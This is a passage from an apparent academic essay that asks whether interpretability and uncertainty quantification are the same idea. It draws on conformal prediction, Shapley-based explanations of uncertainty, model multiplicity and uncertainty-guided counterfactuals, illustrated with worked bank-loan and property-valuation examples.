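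### Whether epistemic uncertainty absorbs the incompleteness

A defender of the one-idea claim could reply that this contrast depends on a narrow notion of uncertainty. Jiménez and colleagues count bias, including the effect of a badly chosen model, as epistemic uncertainty, along with shifts between the training data and the cases the model is later used on. Including such shifts covers some of the incompleteness in safety testing, since a road situation that nobody thought to test may also be missing from the training data.

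The wider definition counts the bias as epistemic uncertainty but doesn't quantify it. Jiménez and colleagues themselves argue that a complete representation of epistemic uncertainty is unattainable, because second-order methods have no access to the true distribution. Doshi-Velez and Kim could accept the wider definition and still distinguish the epistemic uncertainty that people can quantify from the part they can't.

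Even the widest definition of epistemic uncertainty leaves out some kinds of incompleteness. Bias, variance and shifts in the data can each make a model wrong about p(y|x), the true distribution of the outcome y given the features x. Describing errors this way requires someone to have already decided what y is. If the bank knew every applicant's exact probability of default, its epistemic uncertainty would be zero, but it still wouldn't know whether it is fair to refuse people partly because of where they live, or whether default is the right thing to predict. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that uncertainty quantification assumes a closed or stable world. It becomes considerably harder when the process behind the data changes or new classes appear.

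The incompleteness argument, however, is about when people need interpretability. It supports the claim that interpretability and uncertainty quantification meet different needs, but it doesn't rule out that one idea underlies both, because a single thing can meet two needs. A payslip, for example, can prove both a person's income and who employs them. Models that have one property but lack the other are more direct evidence that the two differ.

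### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides such cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it as a way to convert any rough indication of uncertainty, from any model, into a rigorous one. It produces a set or range of outcomes that contains the true outcome with a probability the user chooses. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, the user sets some data aside to measure the model's errors.

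Suppose the bank uses a neural network that nobody can understand to value its flats, and wants ranges that contain the sale price 90 per cent of the time.

1. The bank divides its past sales into two parts. It trains the network on one part and keeps the other, 99 sales, for calibration.
2. For each of the 99 sales, it calculates a score, here the absolute difference between the network's valuation and the actual price.
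3. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration cases and α is the error rate. With 99 cases and an error rate of 10 per cent, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. Suppose it is 35,000.
4. The network values a new flat at 300,000, and the bank reports a range from 265,000 to 335,000.

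The method works because of an assumption called exchangeability. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it in any way leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from the same population meet this condition. If the 99 calibration sales and the new one are exchangeable, the new flat's score is equally likely to come anywhere from 1st to 100th when the bank sorts all 100 scores. The range contains the sale price whenever the new score is no larger than the threshold, which happens if it comes in one of the first 90 places. The probability of that is 90/100, or slightly more if scores can tie. In general,

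P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X stands for the new flat's features, Y for its price and C(X) for the reported range.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, emphasise that this holds for any distribution of the data, even if the sample is small and the model fits very badly. A bad model produces wide ranges. With nine calibration sales, the threshold would be the largest score. With eight, position 8.1 would round up to a ninth score that doesn't exist, so the range would be infinite.

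A common score for a classifier is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. If the threshold is 0.65, the bank reports every outcome with a probability of at least 0.35. An applicant with a 0.7 probability of default gets the set {default}, while one with a 0.6 probability gets {default, repay}, which leaves the outcome undecided.

None of these steps requires knowing how the network reaches its valuations, so an opaque model can have valid uncertainty statements. A model can also be interpretable without them. Anyone can follow the bank's three loan rules, but nobody can tell from them how reliable the decisions are.

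A transparent model's ranges are no more valid either, because the guarantee is the same for every model. If the bank's method were applied to the straight line fitted to the areas of square tiles, with a large calibration sample, the threshold would be about 0.12 square metres. The ranges would contain 90 per cent of the areas for sides of up to 1 metre, even though the line has the wrong shape. For a tile with a side of 3 metres, the range would be 2.71 to 2.95 square metres, but the true area is 9 square metres. The guarantee doesn't cover this tile, because it isn't exchangeable with tiles that are all smaller than 1 metre.

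The same thing can happen to the flats. If every price rises by 50,000 after calibration, the old ranges contain the new price only for flats that the network had overvalued by between 15,000 and 85,000. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a limit on how far coverage can fall. The limit depends on how much the distribution of the model's errors changes when the new case is swapped with an earlier one. A change in the kind of flats on sale therefore lowers coverage little if the distribution of errors stays the same.

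### What the guarantee averages over

The best reply to the argument from separate occurrence is that the guarantee is only an average over cases. Suppose nine-tenths of the flats are ordinary and the rest are unusual. If the ranges contain the price for 95 per cent of the ordinary flats and 45 per cent of the unusual ones, overall coverage is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 85.5% + 4.5% = 90%

The bank can truthfully advertise 90 per cent coverage even if its ranges for unusual flats are wrong more than half the time. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predicted ranges could be right for 95 per cent of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

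The guarantee is also an average over the possible sets of calibration sales the bank could have. Angelopoulos and Bates show how coverage is distributed across these sets. With 99 cases and a 10 per cent error rate, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), so long-run coverage would usually be between about 83 and 95 per cent. They suggest using about 1,000 cases, which typically narrows the range to between 88 and 92 per cent.

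A seller would rather have a guarantee for their own flat. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that no method can usefully provide such a guarantee without assumptions about the data. When features such as floor area vary continuously, almost no past flat matches the new one exactly. Unless the bank assumes that similar flats sell for similar prices, it can't rule out that prices jump at this combination of features, so a method that guarantees coverage for every case has to return ranges of infinite expected length.

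Barber and colleagues then examined a compromise, 95 per cent coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to give everyone a 99.5 per cent range. Even if all the errors fell on a single tenth of the population, the error rate there would be 0.5/0.1 = 5 per cent. They proved that no method can do essentially better, and such ranges are usually very wide.

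The bank can do better for groups it specifies in advance. Cresswell (2025) explains in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that calibrating each group separately gives each its own guarantee, but makes the sets larger on average and leaves fewer calibration cases per group. If only 10 of the 99 sales were unusual flats, the position would be 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the bank would have to use the largest of those 10 errors as the threshold.

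Conformal prediction alone therefore gives less than a person asking about their own case wants. This does not show that interpretability is necessary, because the missing part depends on assumptions rather than on interpretability. A designer can state an assumption such as "similar flats sell for similar prices" in one line and build it into a model that nobody can follow, as designers do with the kernel of a Gaussian process.

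### A strong notion that doesn't mention interpretability

Whether a "strong notion" of uncertainty quantification requires interpretability depends on what "strong" means, which Sokol and colleagues don't formally define.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a candidate called epistemic calibration. It applies to models that give a spread of probabilities for each case. Among all the cases that receive the same spread, the outcome must occur as often as the mean of that spread indicates:

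P(Y = 1 | spread = Ψ) = mean of Ψ

Hoarau's standard is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose the bank's model gives 2,000 applicants a mean default probability of 0.7, half of them with a narrow spread and half with a wide one. If 600 applicants in the narrow group default and 800 in the wide group do, ordinary calibration is perfect, because 1,400 of 2,000 is 70 per cent. The model still fails Hoarau's standard, because neither group defaults at a rate of 70 per cent.

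Hoarau proves that a model meets the standard exactly when the variance of the spread equals the average squared gap between the probabilities in the spread and the actual frequency. This average always equals the variance plus the squared distance between the mean and the frequency, so it equals the variance only when the mean equals the frequency. The definition refers to a model's outputs and what happens afterwards, so either a neural network or a decision tree could satisfy it.

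Epistemic calibration may be too weak a requirement, though. A model that gives every applicant the bank's overall default rate of 12 per cent, with no spread, would satisfy it while reporting zero epistemic uncertainty about applicants it can't distinguish. Hoarau compares predictions with the average frequency among cases that receive the same prediction, whereas Jiménez and colleagues compare them with the true probability for each x. Hoarau regards the two approaches as complementary.

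A stricter definition could require that, for each applicant, the spread reflects how far the model's probabilities lie from that applicant's true probability. This definition doesn't mention interpretability either. Nobody can check this requirement on real applicants, because each one repays or defaults only once and the true probability remains unknown. Readable assumptions would help an expert judge whether the spread is plausible, but so would tests on artificial data with a known answer, which researchers can also run on opaque models. Interpretability is therefore one source of evidence for strong uncertainty quantification, but the definition doesn't make it necessary.

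Another reason Cresswell gives for keeping the two apart is that each can interfere with the other. An explanation of a doubtful prediction may make people too confident in it, and it is harder to explain why a model returned a set of several outcomes than why it chose one. But such conflict is weak evidence that they are different things. Cresswell also mentions that several common definitions of group fairness are provably incompatible, and people still regard them all as definitions of fairness.

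### Readers and outcomes

Interpretability also seems to be judged by a different standard from uncertainty quantification, one that depends on the reader. A short decision tree may be clear to a loan officer but meaningless to an applicant who has never seen one. The reader makes no difference to whether a predicted range of 265,000 to 335,000 contains the sale price.

*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) argues that what a person understands of a model depends on context and background knowledge, and that we should not expect a doctor or a parole officer to understand one as a computer scientist would. Drawing on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, it also accepts that understanding can rest on simplifications that are literally false. A loan officer who thinks of the bank's model as "debts against income" may understand it well enough for the job, even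 if the model also gives small weights to six other features. The same allowance does not extend to uncertainty estimates, such as ranges labelled "90 per cent" that contain the true value only 70 per cent of the time.

Rudin and colleagues define interpretability by the model's form rather than its audience, but form doesn't depend on outcomes either. A decision tree can have five leaves even if all its predictions are wrong.

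### Relying on methods that nobody can follow

Philosophers have debated a similar contrast in discussions of opacity. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, distinguishes two ways to justify believing an algorithm's output. Advocates of transparency look inside the algorithm and show how it arrived at the output. Advocates of computational reliabilism hold that a belief is justified if it comes from an algorithm that tends to give true outputs, whether or not anyone can follow the steps. *Grounds for trust* (2019) set out this view for computer simulations. Durán compares trust in a reliable algorithm to trust in a microscope, which rests on the laws of optics, on what skilled users already know and on a scientific community that can accept or reject an observation.

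Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, apply this approach to the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes around the world. The telescopes sample so little of the incoming signal that very different images fit the data, and algorithms have to fill the gaps. Doboszewski and Elder argue that scientists can establish the reliability of an opaque algorithm without interpretability if the training data cover a wide range of possibilities, if they track the biases the algorithm may introduce, and if they first test it where other methods have already given answers. Where no such answers exist, scientists look for agreement between independent methods.

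Some of the algorithms they discuss also quantify uncertainty. One of them, α-DPI, uses a neural network to generate possible values for features such as the diameter of the bright ring around a black hole, then weights those values by how well they fit the telescope data. Scientists therefore get a distribution of plausible values from a network whose workings they can't follow.

Doboszewski and Elder also describe a model that failed on new data. Researchers trained it on about a million galaxies from 2,000 simulated universes, and it could estimate a universe's density of matter to within about 10 per cent from a single galaxy. It failed on galaxies from a different family of simulations, and its opacity made it hard to find out why. An interpretable model might have helped the researchers diagnose the problem, but they discovered it by comparing predictions with known answers.

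A good record of outcomes can also be insufficient to justify believing a model's prediction. Durán discusses a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people who had criminal convictions or were wanted by the police from everyone else. Its AUC was 0.954, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that facial features cannot justify believing that a person is a criminal, however accurate the network is.

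If Wu and Zhang had applied conformal prediction to this network and calibrated it on a random sample of the photographs, its prediction sets would have contained the right label for the rest as often as promised. That guarantee would cover labels in one collection of photographs and would not justify accusing a stranger. Seeing what is wrong requires some knowledge of faces and crime, and Durán concedes that an explanation of which features the network used could in principle provide grounds for an objection. The uncertainty estimate for an output can therefore be valid even when there is no good reason to act on that output.

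The two are less separate than this suggests, because understanding also depends partly on evidence about the world. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises the philosopher Emily Sullivan's idea of "link uncertainty", the gap between what a model predicts and what happens in reality. Sullivan argues that people can gain understanding from an opaque model if enough evidence connects it to the phenomenon, and that weak evidence limits understanding more than opacity does. But her argument concerns understanding why borrowers default, not how the bank's model works, and someone can understand a decision tree completely without learning anything true about borrowers from it.

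Uncertainty estimates depend on people. Bird, Williamson and Leonelli (2023), in *On the meaning of uncertainty for ethical AI*, consider one neural network fitted in two ways. If the modeller fits it by maximum likelihood, a probability of 0.7 broadly estimates how often people with identical features default on a loan. If the modeller adds a prior and uses Bayes' rule, 0.7 expresses the modeller's own degree of belief. A loan officer who acts on that probability adopts the modeller's belief. Bird and colleagues argue that the officer is justified in doing so only if the modeller can explain the judgements behind it well enough for the officer to decide whether to accept them.

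Outcomes are also a weaker check on epistemic uncertainty than on predictions. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, analysed methods that train a model to output second-order predictions directly, and showed that the proposed loss functions don't favour a faithful representation of the model's epistemic uncertainty. The fair coin and the trick coin suggest why it is hard to design one that does. Both have a probability of 1/2 of landing heads on the next toss, so the result can't show which owner described their knowledge correctly.

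The argument from different standards is therefore strongest for prediction ranges and calibrated probabilities, which anyone can check by counting outcomes. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty are also judged by whether the modeller's assumptions are reasonable, which requires understanding those assumptions. Interpretability and uncertainty quantification are closest here, although understanding a model's assumptions is not the same as following how it reaches its predictions.

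## Uncertain explanations and explained uncertainty

Researchers also measure how uncertain explanations are and explain why models are uncertain. If interpretability and uncertainty quantification were the same idea in a strong sense, combining them in these ways should produce little new information, just as a bank learns nothing by converting a 0.7 probability of default into a 0.3 probability of repayment and back again.

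### Two models that predict equally well

Model multiplicity can cast doubt on both a prediction and its explanation. Suppose the bank has two models that were equally accurate on past borrowers. Model A predicts that anyone who earns at least 40,000 will repay, and Model B predicts that anyone with at least 8,000 in savings will. Nearly every past borrower met both conditions or neither, so the bank can't tell from its records which model is right. Each model gives a probability of 0.9 to the outcome it predicts.

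| Applicant | Income | Savings | Repayment probability (A) | Repayment probability (B) | Epistemic part (bits) | Change needed under A | Change needed under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 30,000 | 6,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Earn 10,000 more | Save 2,000 more |
| Pilot | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.531 | None | Save 3,000 more |

The models disagree about the pilot, so the epistemic part is high. They agree about the cook, so the epistemic part is 0, but their advice conflicts. A raise of 10,000 would meet Model A's requirement but make no difference to Model B's decision. Conversely, if a Model C required an income of 45,000, it would disagree with Model A about an applicant earning 42,000, even though both models use only income.

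The same cause produces both kinds of doubt, but not always for the same applicants, and neither kind is a reliable measure of the other. The conflict arises even though anyone can read both models in full. The bank can use the conflict when choosing a model. Sokol and colleagues suggest that when several models perform about equally well, a designer should consider how many people would get at least one acceptable counterfactual from each.

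Whether the cook's explanation is uncertain depends on what it is supposed to explain. If the bank uses Model A, the cook does need to earn 10,000 more. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between auditing a model and using it to learn about the world. An auditor of Model A can ignore Model B, but Model B matters to someone who wants to know whether income or savings predicts repayment, and to a cook who has to apply again after the bank retrains its model.

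### Variation from the data, the model and the explainer

An explanation can change each time someone computes it, even if the model stays the same. LIME, a popular post hoc method, makes random variations of an input, records the model's outputs for them and fits a sparse linear model to the results. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. Cresswell cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that the weights depend strongly on the random noise and the number of variations, enough to change the order of the most important features.

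Suppose that with unlimited variations, LIME would give the applicant's debts a weight of 0.30 and their income a weight of 0.25. With 100 variations, each weight might have a standard error of 0.05. If the errors are independent and normal, the difference between the weights has a standard error of 0.07, and LIME ranks income above debts about 24 per cent of the time. With 10,000 variations, the standard error of each weight falls to 0.005, and LIME almost never reverses the order. The bank can therefore remove this uncertainty with more computing time and needs no data on new borrowers. The uncertainty affects only the explanation, since the prediction stays the same throughout. Someone who reads a short decision tree directly doesn't face it.

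Other variation comes from the data and the model. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a researcher who wants to know how pupils' grades in mathematics relate to their grades in Portuguese, using real records from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20. The researcher trains a neural network on all the recorded attributes. For each Portuguese grade, the researcher then averages the network's predictions over the pupils who have that grade, which gives a curve. Two errors separate this curve from the true relationship:

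- Estimation error is the gap between the curve from the available pupils and the curve that the same network would give with unlimited pupils.
- Model error is the gap between the network's curve and the curve that the best possible predictor would give.

Freiesleben and colleagues estimated both by resampling and drew 95 per cent confidence intervals around the curve. Most of the uncertainty came from model error. The intervals were narrow for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, where there were few pupils.

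The intervals cover variance but not bias, the same weakness that Jiménez and colleagues found in estimates of epistemic uncertainty. To interpret them as intervals for the true relationship, the researcher has to assume that the learning algorithm is right on average, which Freiesleben and colleagues admit nobody can test. This assumption is false for the straight line fitted to the areas of square tiles. With a million tiles, an analyst could report with almost no doubt that each extra metre of side adds one square metre of area, but for large tiles that explanation would be as wrong as the line's predictions.

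Explanations and predictions can therefore go wrong for the same statistical reasons, and in linear regression they partly share one measure of uncertainty. Before training the network, the researcher fits a line to the Portuguese grade alone:

predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The slope of 0.77 is the explanation, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.63 to 0.91. For the intercept, the interval is 10.05 to 10.88. These intervals imply standard errors of about 0.07 and 0.21, so the standard error of the predicted average for pupils with Portuguese grade x is

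√(0.21² + 0.07² × (x − 12.55)²)

For pupils with a grade of 18, this is about 0.44, and the slope accounts for about three-quarters of the variance. Most of the prediction's epistemic uncertainty is then uncertainty about the explanation. This is probably the best case for the one-idea claim. Even here, though, uncertainty about the slope, however large, adds nothing to the uncertainty of the prediction for a pupil with an average Portuguese grade.

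Much of the research on explanations borrows the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" without this connection. According to Sokol and colleagues, researchers use "aleatoric" for how much an explanation changes when the input varies, and "epistemic" for how much it changes across repeated computations for the same input. This use of "epistemic" mixes variation from the model with variation from the explainer. LIME's noise would count as epistemic even though more loan records wouldn't reduce it. An explanation could also have epistemic uncertainty when the model outputs only "approve" or "refuse". Sokol and colleagues think researchers need to base these definitions on transparent models, which need no separate explainer.

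### Several explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat claims about how a neural network works as statistical inferences, with error margins and tests against chance. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for false positives.

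The paper's version of the dead salmon is a neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing. One experiment used probes, small classifiers that researchers train to detect some property from a network's internal activity. The probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activity of BERT, a language model. At every layer they did better than guessing, which a researcher could easily take as evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment there. The paper then repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights and calculated

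p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random copies and b is how many of them scored at least as well as the trained model. By this test, no layer of the trained model was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. The paper points out that the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of it is already present in the representations of individual words, and random layers pass it on.

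This kind of false discovery is fairly easy to prevent. A harder problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. The paper describes an explanation as a simplified model e that has to answer a set of questions q about the network, such as what it would output if someone changed one internal value. The best explanation has the smallest average error:

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

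where D measures how far apart the two answers are. This has the same form as choosing a model from a model class, and some of the same things can go wrong. There may be too few observations, or no explanation of the permitted kind may fit well. If several explanations tie for the smallest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

Its smallest example is a network with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" both fit every input, and a preference for simplicity can't decide between them because the two units play identical roles. An experimenter can test them by setting A to 1 while X is 0. The network then outputs 1, which contradicts "B produces the output". Setting B to 1 instead rules out "A produces the output". Only "both units contribute" fits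 all the results.

The output in this example is certain, since anyone can list what the network does for both inputs. Only the explanation is undetermined, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix this.

Transparent models can have a similar problem. Suppose an applicant under the bank's three loan rules has debts above half of their income and has also missed a payment. The list stops at the debt rule, so the stated reason for the refusal is debt. If the applicant pays off the debts, the bank will refuse them again because of the missed payment. But a reader of the transparent model can see both rules at once, whereas someone who could only test single changes to the application would find that none of them helps.

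### Explaining why a model is uncertain

An explanation of uncertainty would show the self-employed beekeeper why the bank's model is unsure, whatever it predicts. CLUE, which Antorán and colleagues published in 2021, does this with a kind of counterfactual. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, describe it as a method for Bayesian neural networks that generates an input as similar as possible to the original but with as little uncertainty as possible. Unlike an ordinary counterfactual, this input doesn't have to change the decision. For the beekeeper, CLUE might generate an applicant with the same income and debts but a salaried job, which suggests that the type of employment makes the model unsure.

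Watson and colleagues developed a method that works with any type of model and divides the uncertainty among the features. It uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games and share out a total among players according to what each one adds. In an explanation, the features are the players. If there are d features, the share of feature j is

φ(j) = Σ_S [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

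where S runs over every set of features that doesn't include j, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the payoff from knowing only those features. In the usual version, the payoff is the model's expected prediction. Watson and colleagues replace it with measures of uncertainty such as entropy.

Watson and colleagues show why this matters with an outcome drawn from a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z, where X and Z are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The usual Shapley values give all the credit to X, because the best prediction is always X. But Z determines how far the outcome is likely to be from that prediction. The table shows the shares of X and Z in two cases, using the version of the payoff from their experiments and assuming X and Z are independent.

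| Case | Prediction: share of X | Prediction: share of Z | Entropy: share of X | Entropy: share of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0.8, Z = 0.9 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | +1.29 bits |
| X = 0.8, Z = 0.1 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | −1.88 bits |

A person who had only the explanation of the prediction would treat these cases as identical. This is good evidence that explanations and uncertainty estimates meet different needs, because an explanation of a prediction can be complete and still omit everything that matters to the prediction's uncertainty. A designer could build a transparent model that outputs both a mean and a standard deviation. Uncertainty would then be one of the outputs that people can interpret, but it would still not be the same thing as interpretability.

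Watson and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with ten features, five of which determined the outcome's average and the other five its variance. They trained one model on 2,000 cases to predict the average and another to predict the variance. On 1,000 new cases, the shares of each model's irrelevant features clustered around zero. In another experiment, they added a little noise to one feature in the test sets of four public data sets, and the method attributed the extra uncertainty to that feature. A bank could use the method to discover that one branch has started to record incomes differently.

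They also used split conformal prediction to put ranges around the Shapley values, so their explanations of uncertainty had uncertainty estimates too. In the experiment with ten features, the ranges reached the guaranteed 90 per cent coverage for every feature. Explaining the uncertainty and estimating the uncertainty of the explanations each added information, unlike the bank's conversion of 0.7 into 0.3 and back.

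An explanation of uncertainty can't be more reliable than the estimate it explains. The straight-line model gives almost no epistemic uncertainty for a tile with a side of 3 metres. That estimate is far too small, and Shapley values would only divide it among the features. Watson and colleagues also acknowledge that their method inherits the known problems of Shapley values. One is that the method may have to evaluate the model on combinations of features unlike any in the data.

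### Choosing an explanation by its uncertainty

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* proposes a procedure for fitting the explanation to each case. If the epistemic uncertainty is high, the system withholds the usual explanation and reports that the model lacks relevant training data. If only the aleatoric uncertainty is high, it gives a counterfactual, because cases with different outcomes lie close together and a small change to the input should be enough to change the prediction. If both are low, it lists the most important features, because small changes to the input should not alter the list much.

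The paper tested these expectations on ten tabular data sets with several ways of estimating uncertainty. It used the nearest training example with a different outcome as the counterfactual. With an estimator based on each case's nearest neighbours, higher aleatoric uncertainty went with closer counterfactuals in all ten data sets, with rank correlations from −0.45 to −0.89 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). With an ensemble, the correlations were mostly weaker, and two were positive. The method itself may produce part of the neighbour-based correlation, because the uncertainty estimate and the distance to the counterfactual both depend on nearby training examples.

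For lists of important features, the paper measured how much the Shapley values changed under small changes to the input. In seven of the ten data sets, the values were less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was higher. This rose to nine data sets after the paper left out the 30 per cent of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty. On a data set about wines, the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and instability rose from −0.31 to 0.52. These figures again come from the neighbour-based estimator. With the ensemble, leaving out the uncertain cases lowered the correlation about as often as it raised it.

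There is less evidence for withholding explanations. The paper mainly illustrates this step with the most uncertain case in each of two data sets. One was a glass sample that differed from the rest on the two features ranked highest in its explanation, and the other was an image of a digit, for which the counterfactual made no sense.

Withholding an explanation can also deprive people of useful information. If the bank refuses the beekeeper, "with 4,000 less debt, the model would have approved you" may be a true statement about the model even if its predictions for beekeepers are unreliable. Someone who wants to contest the refusal needs that statement as well as the warning. The procedure suits people who want advice about the world better than people who want to know what the bank's model did. In either case, it uses uncertainty as a guide to explanations that other methods produce, which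 fits the claim that interpretability and uncertainty quantification complement each other.

### Counterfactuals built from uncertainty estimates

Sokol and colleagues propose a closer link, using uncertainty to define much of what makes a counterfactual good. They build on Schut and colleagues, who connected epistemic uncertainty to realism and aleatoric uncertainty to ambiguity.

A counterfactual is plausible if it describes a case that could occur in real life. Epistemic uncertainty is usually high where training data are sparse, so Sokol and colleagues rewrite plausibility as low epistemic uncertainty. A counterfactual is discriminative if people can clearly distinguish it from similar cases that don't have the desired outcome. Aleatoric uncertainty is high where the classes overlap, so discriminativeness becomes low aleatoric uncertainty. If c is the desired outcome and EU and AU are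 the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the entropy, the search is for the x′ that

- maximises p(c | x′) subject to EU(x′) ≈ 0, for plausibility
- maximises p(c | x′) subject to AU(x′) ≈ 0, for discriminativeness.

They rewrite other properties by averaging over the area around x′. A robust counterfactual, for example, still works after the bank retrains its model, and they express this robustness as low total uncertainty around x′.

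The account by Sokol and colleagues implies that uncertainty doesn't capture everything that makes an explanation good. A useful counterfactual should be close to the original case and change few features, and they call distance "orthogonal" to uncertainty. They also say that people usually have to specify by hand which features can change and in which direction, since age, for example, can only increase.

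For this reason, they built two versions of their method. Both start from the original case and change it in small steps. Until the probability of the desired outcome reaches 0.5, each step aims to raise that probability and keep epistemic uncertainty low in the surrounding area. After that, the method also lowers aleatoric uncertainty. One version uses only uncertainty, and the other adds a penalty for distance from the original case.

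They tested both on nine tabular data sets that are common in research on explanations: bank, breast cancer, churn, COMPAS, diabetes, FICO, home, housing and titanic. They removed all features that weren't continuous, so the tests don't cover yes-or-no features such as self-employment. Three of the baselines, Growing Spheres, DICE and FACE, ignore uncertainty, and CLUE was the fourth. There were six metrics:

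- validity, how far the probability of the desired outcome falls short of 1
- similarity, the distance from the original case
- sparsity, the share of features that change
- plausibility, the distance to the nearest real case
- discriminativeness, how accurately the original and the counterfactual together classify nearby real cases, if each of those cases gets the class of whichever is closer
- stability, how much the counterfactual changes when the original case changes slightly.

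The table gives the results for validity (restated as the probability of the desired outcome) and plausibility. Distances are in units based on each feature's typical spread.

| Data set | Probability, uncertainty only | Probability, with distance | Distance to real case, uncertainty only | Distance to real case, with distance | Distance to real case, DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.95 | 0.82 | 104.7 | 1.2 | 652.8 |
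| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.99 | 780.4 | 753.6 | 0.8 |
| Churn | 1.00 | 0.69 | 16.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| COMPAS | 0.99 | 0.56 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Diabetes | 0.98 | 0.60 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| FICO | 0.98 | 0.66 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Home | 0.99 | 0.77 | 190.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Housing | 0.97 | 0.66 | 29.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Titanic | 0.99 | 0.51 | 55.7 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Without the distance penalty, the method almost always reached the desired outcome, and overall it did best on validity and discriminativeness. But it did poorly on similarity, stability and plausibility, and many of its counterfactuals were far from any real case. Adding the penalty fixed this for every data set except breast cancer. It also gave the method the best stability and left it about level with the baselines on sparsity. But it lowered the probability of the desired outcome from 0.98 to 0.69 on average, and to barely above one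 half for titanic. Sokol and colleagues describe the penalized version as highly competitive, which seems fair. It came closer to real cases than DICE did in seven of the nine data sets. FACE always scores a perfect 0 on plausibility because it takes its counterfactuals from the training data. CLUE, the other uncertainty-based method, found counterfactuals only for COMPAS, so the comparison with it rests on a single data set.

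Sokol and colleagues attribute the weak plausibility of the uncertainty-only version to the metric's dependence on distance. This is reasonable for small differences but harder to accept for breast cancer, where the method was supposed to keep epistemic uncertainty low and still ended up 780 units from any real case. More likely, the ensemble was confident where it had no data.

Sokol and colleagues also tested each rewritten property separately, and report that the definitions based on epistemic uncertainty did best on plausibility when they pooled the data sets. The results for individual data sets are less clear. Requiring low epistemic uncertainty brought counterfactuals closer to real cases than maximising the probability of the desired outcome did in only three of the nine data sets. On discriminativeness, the definitions based purely on epistemic uncertainty did somewhat better than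 those that included aleatoric uncertainty, although aleatoric uncertainty was supposed to capture that property. They acknowledge that their discriminativeness metric is flawed, because a counterfactual very close to the decision boundary can score well.

The results also depended on how Sokol and colleagues estimated uncertainty. Their main experiments used DARE, an ensemble method that regularises the networks' weights to improve its uncertainty estimates. When they used a standard deep ensemble instead, its members hardly differed and its epistemic estimates were mostly close to 0, so requiring low epistemic uncertainty had almost no effect. On the titanic dataset, this requirement reduced the distance to the nearest real case from 63.9 to 5.0 with DARE, but the distance stayed at 31.9 with the standard ensemble. An ensemble trained on adversarial examples also seemed to give very low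 epistemic estimates. Sokol and colleagues conclude that their definitions work fully only when the underlying uncertainty estimates are reliable.

All three ensembles consist of neural networks, so the experiments test only whether uncertainty estimates can improve explanations of opaque models, not whether a strong notion of uncertainty quantification requires interpretability. If anything, the success of DARE shows that an opaque model's estimates can be useful. A proper test would compare an ensemble's uncertainty estimates with those of transparent models, such as decision trees that store training counts in their leaves, on the same data.

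## How each is measured and whether one measure could serve both

Most uncertainty scores compare a model's outputs with actual outcomes, while most interpretability measures test what people can do with a model or count elements of its structure.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule penalizes predicted probabilities in a way that gives a forecaster no reason to report anything except an honest estimate. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) defines a rule as proper if, when outcomes follow a distribution p, no prediction has a lower expected loss than p itself. The rule is strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher expected loss.

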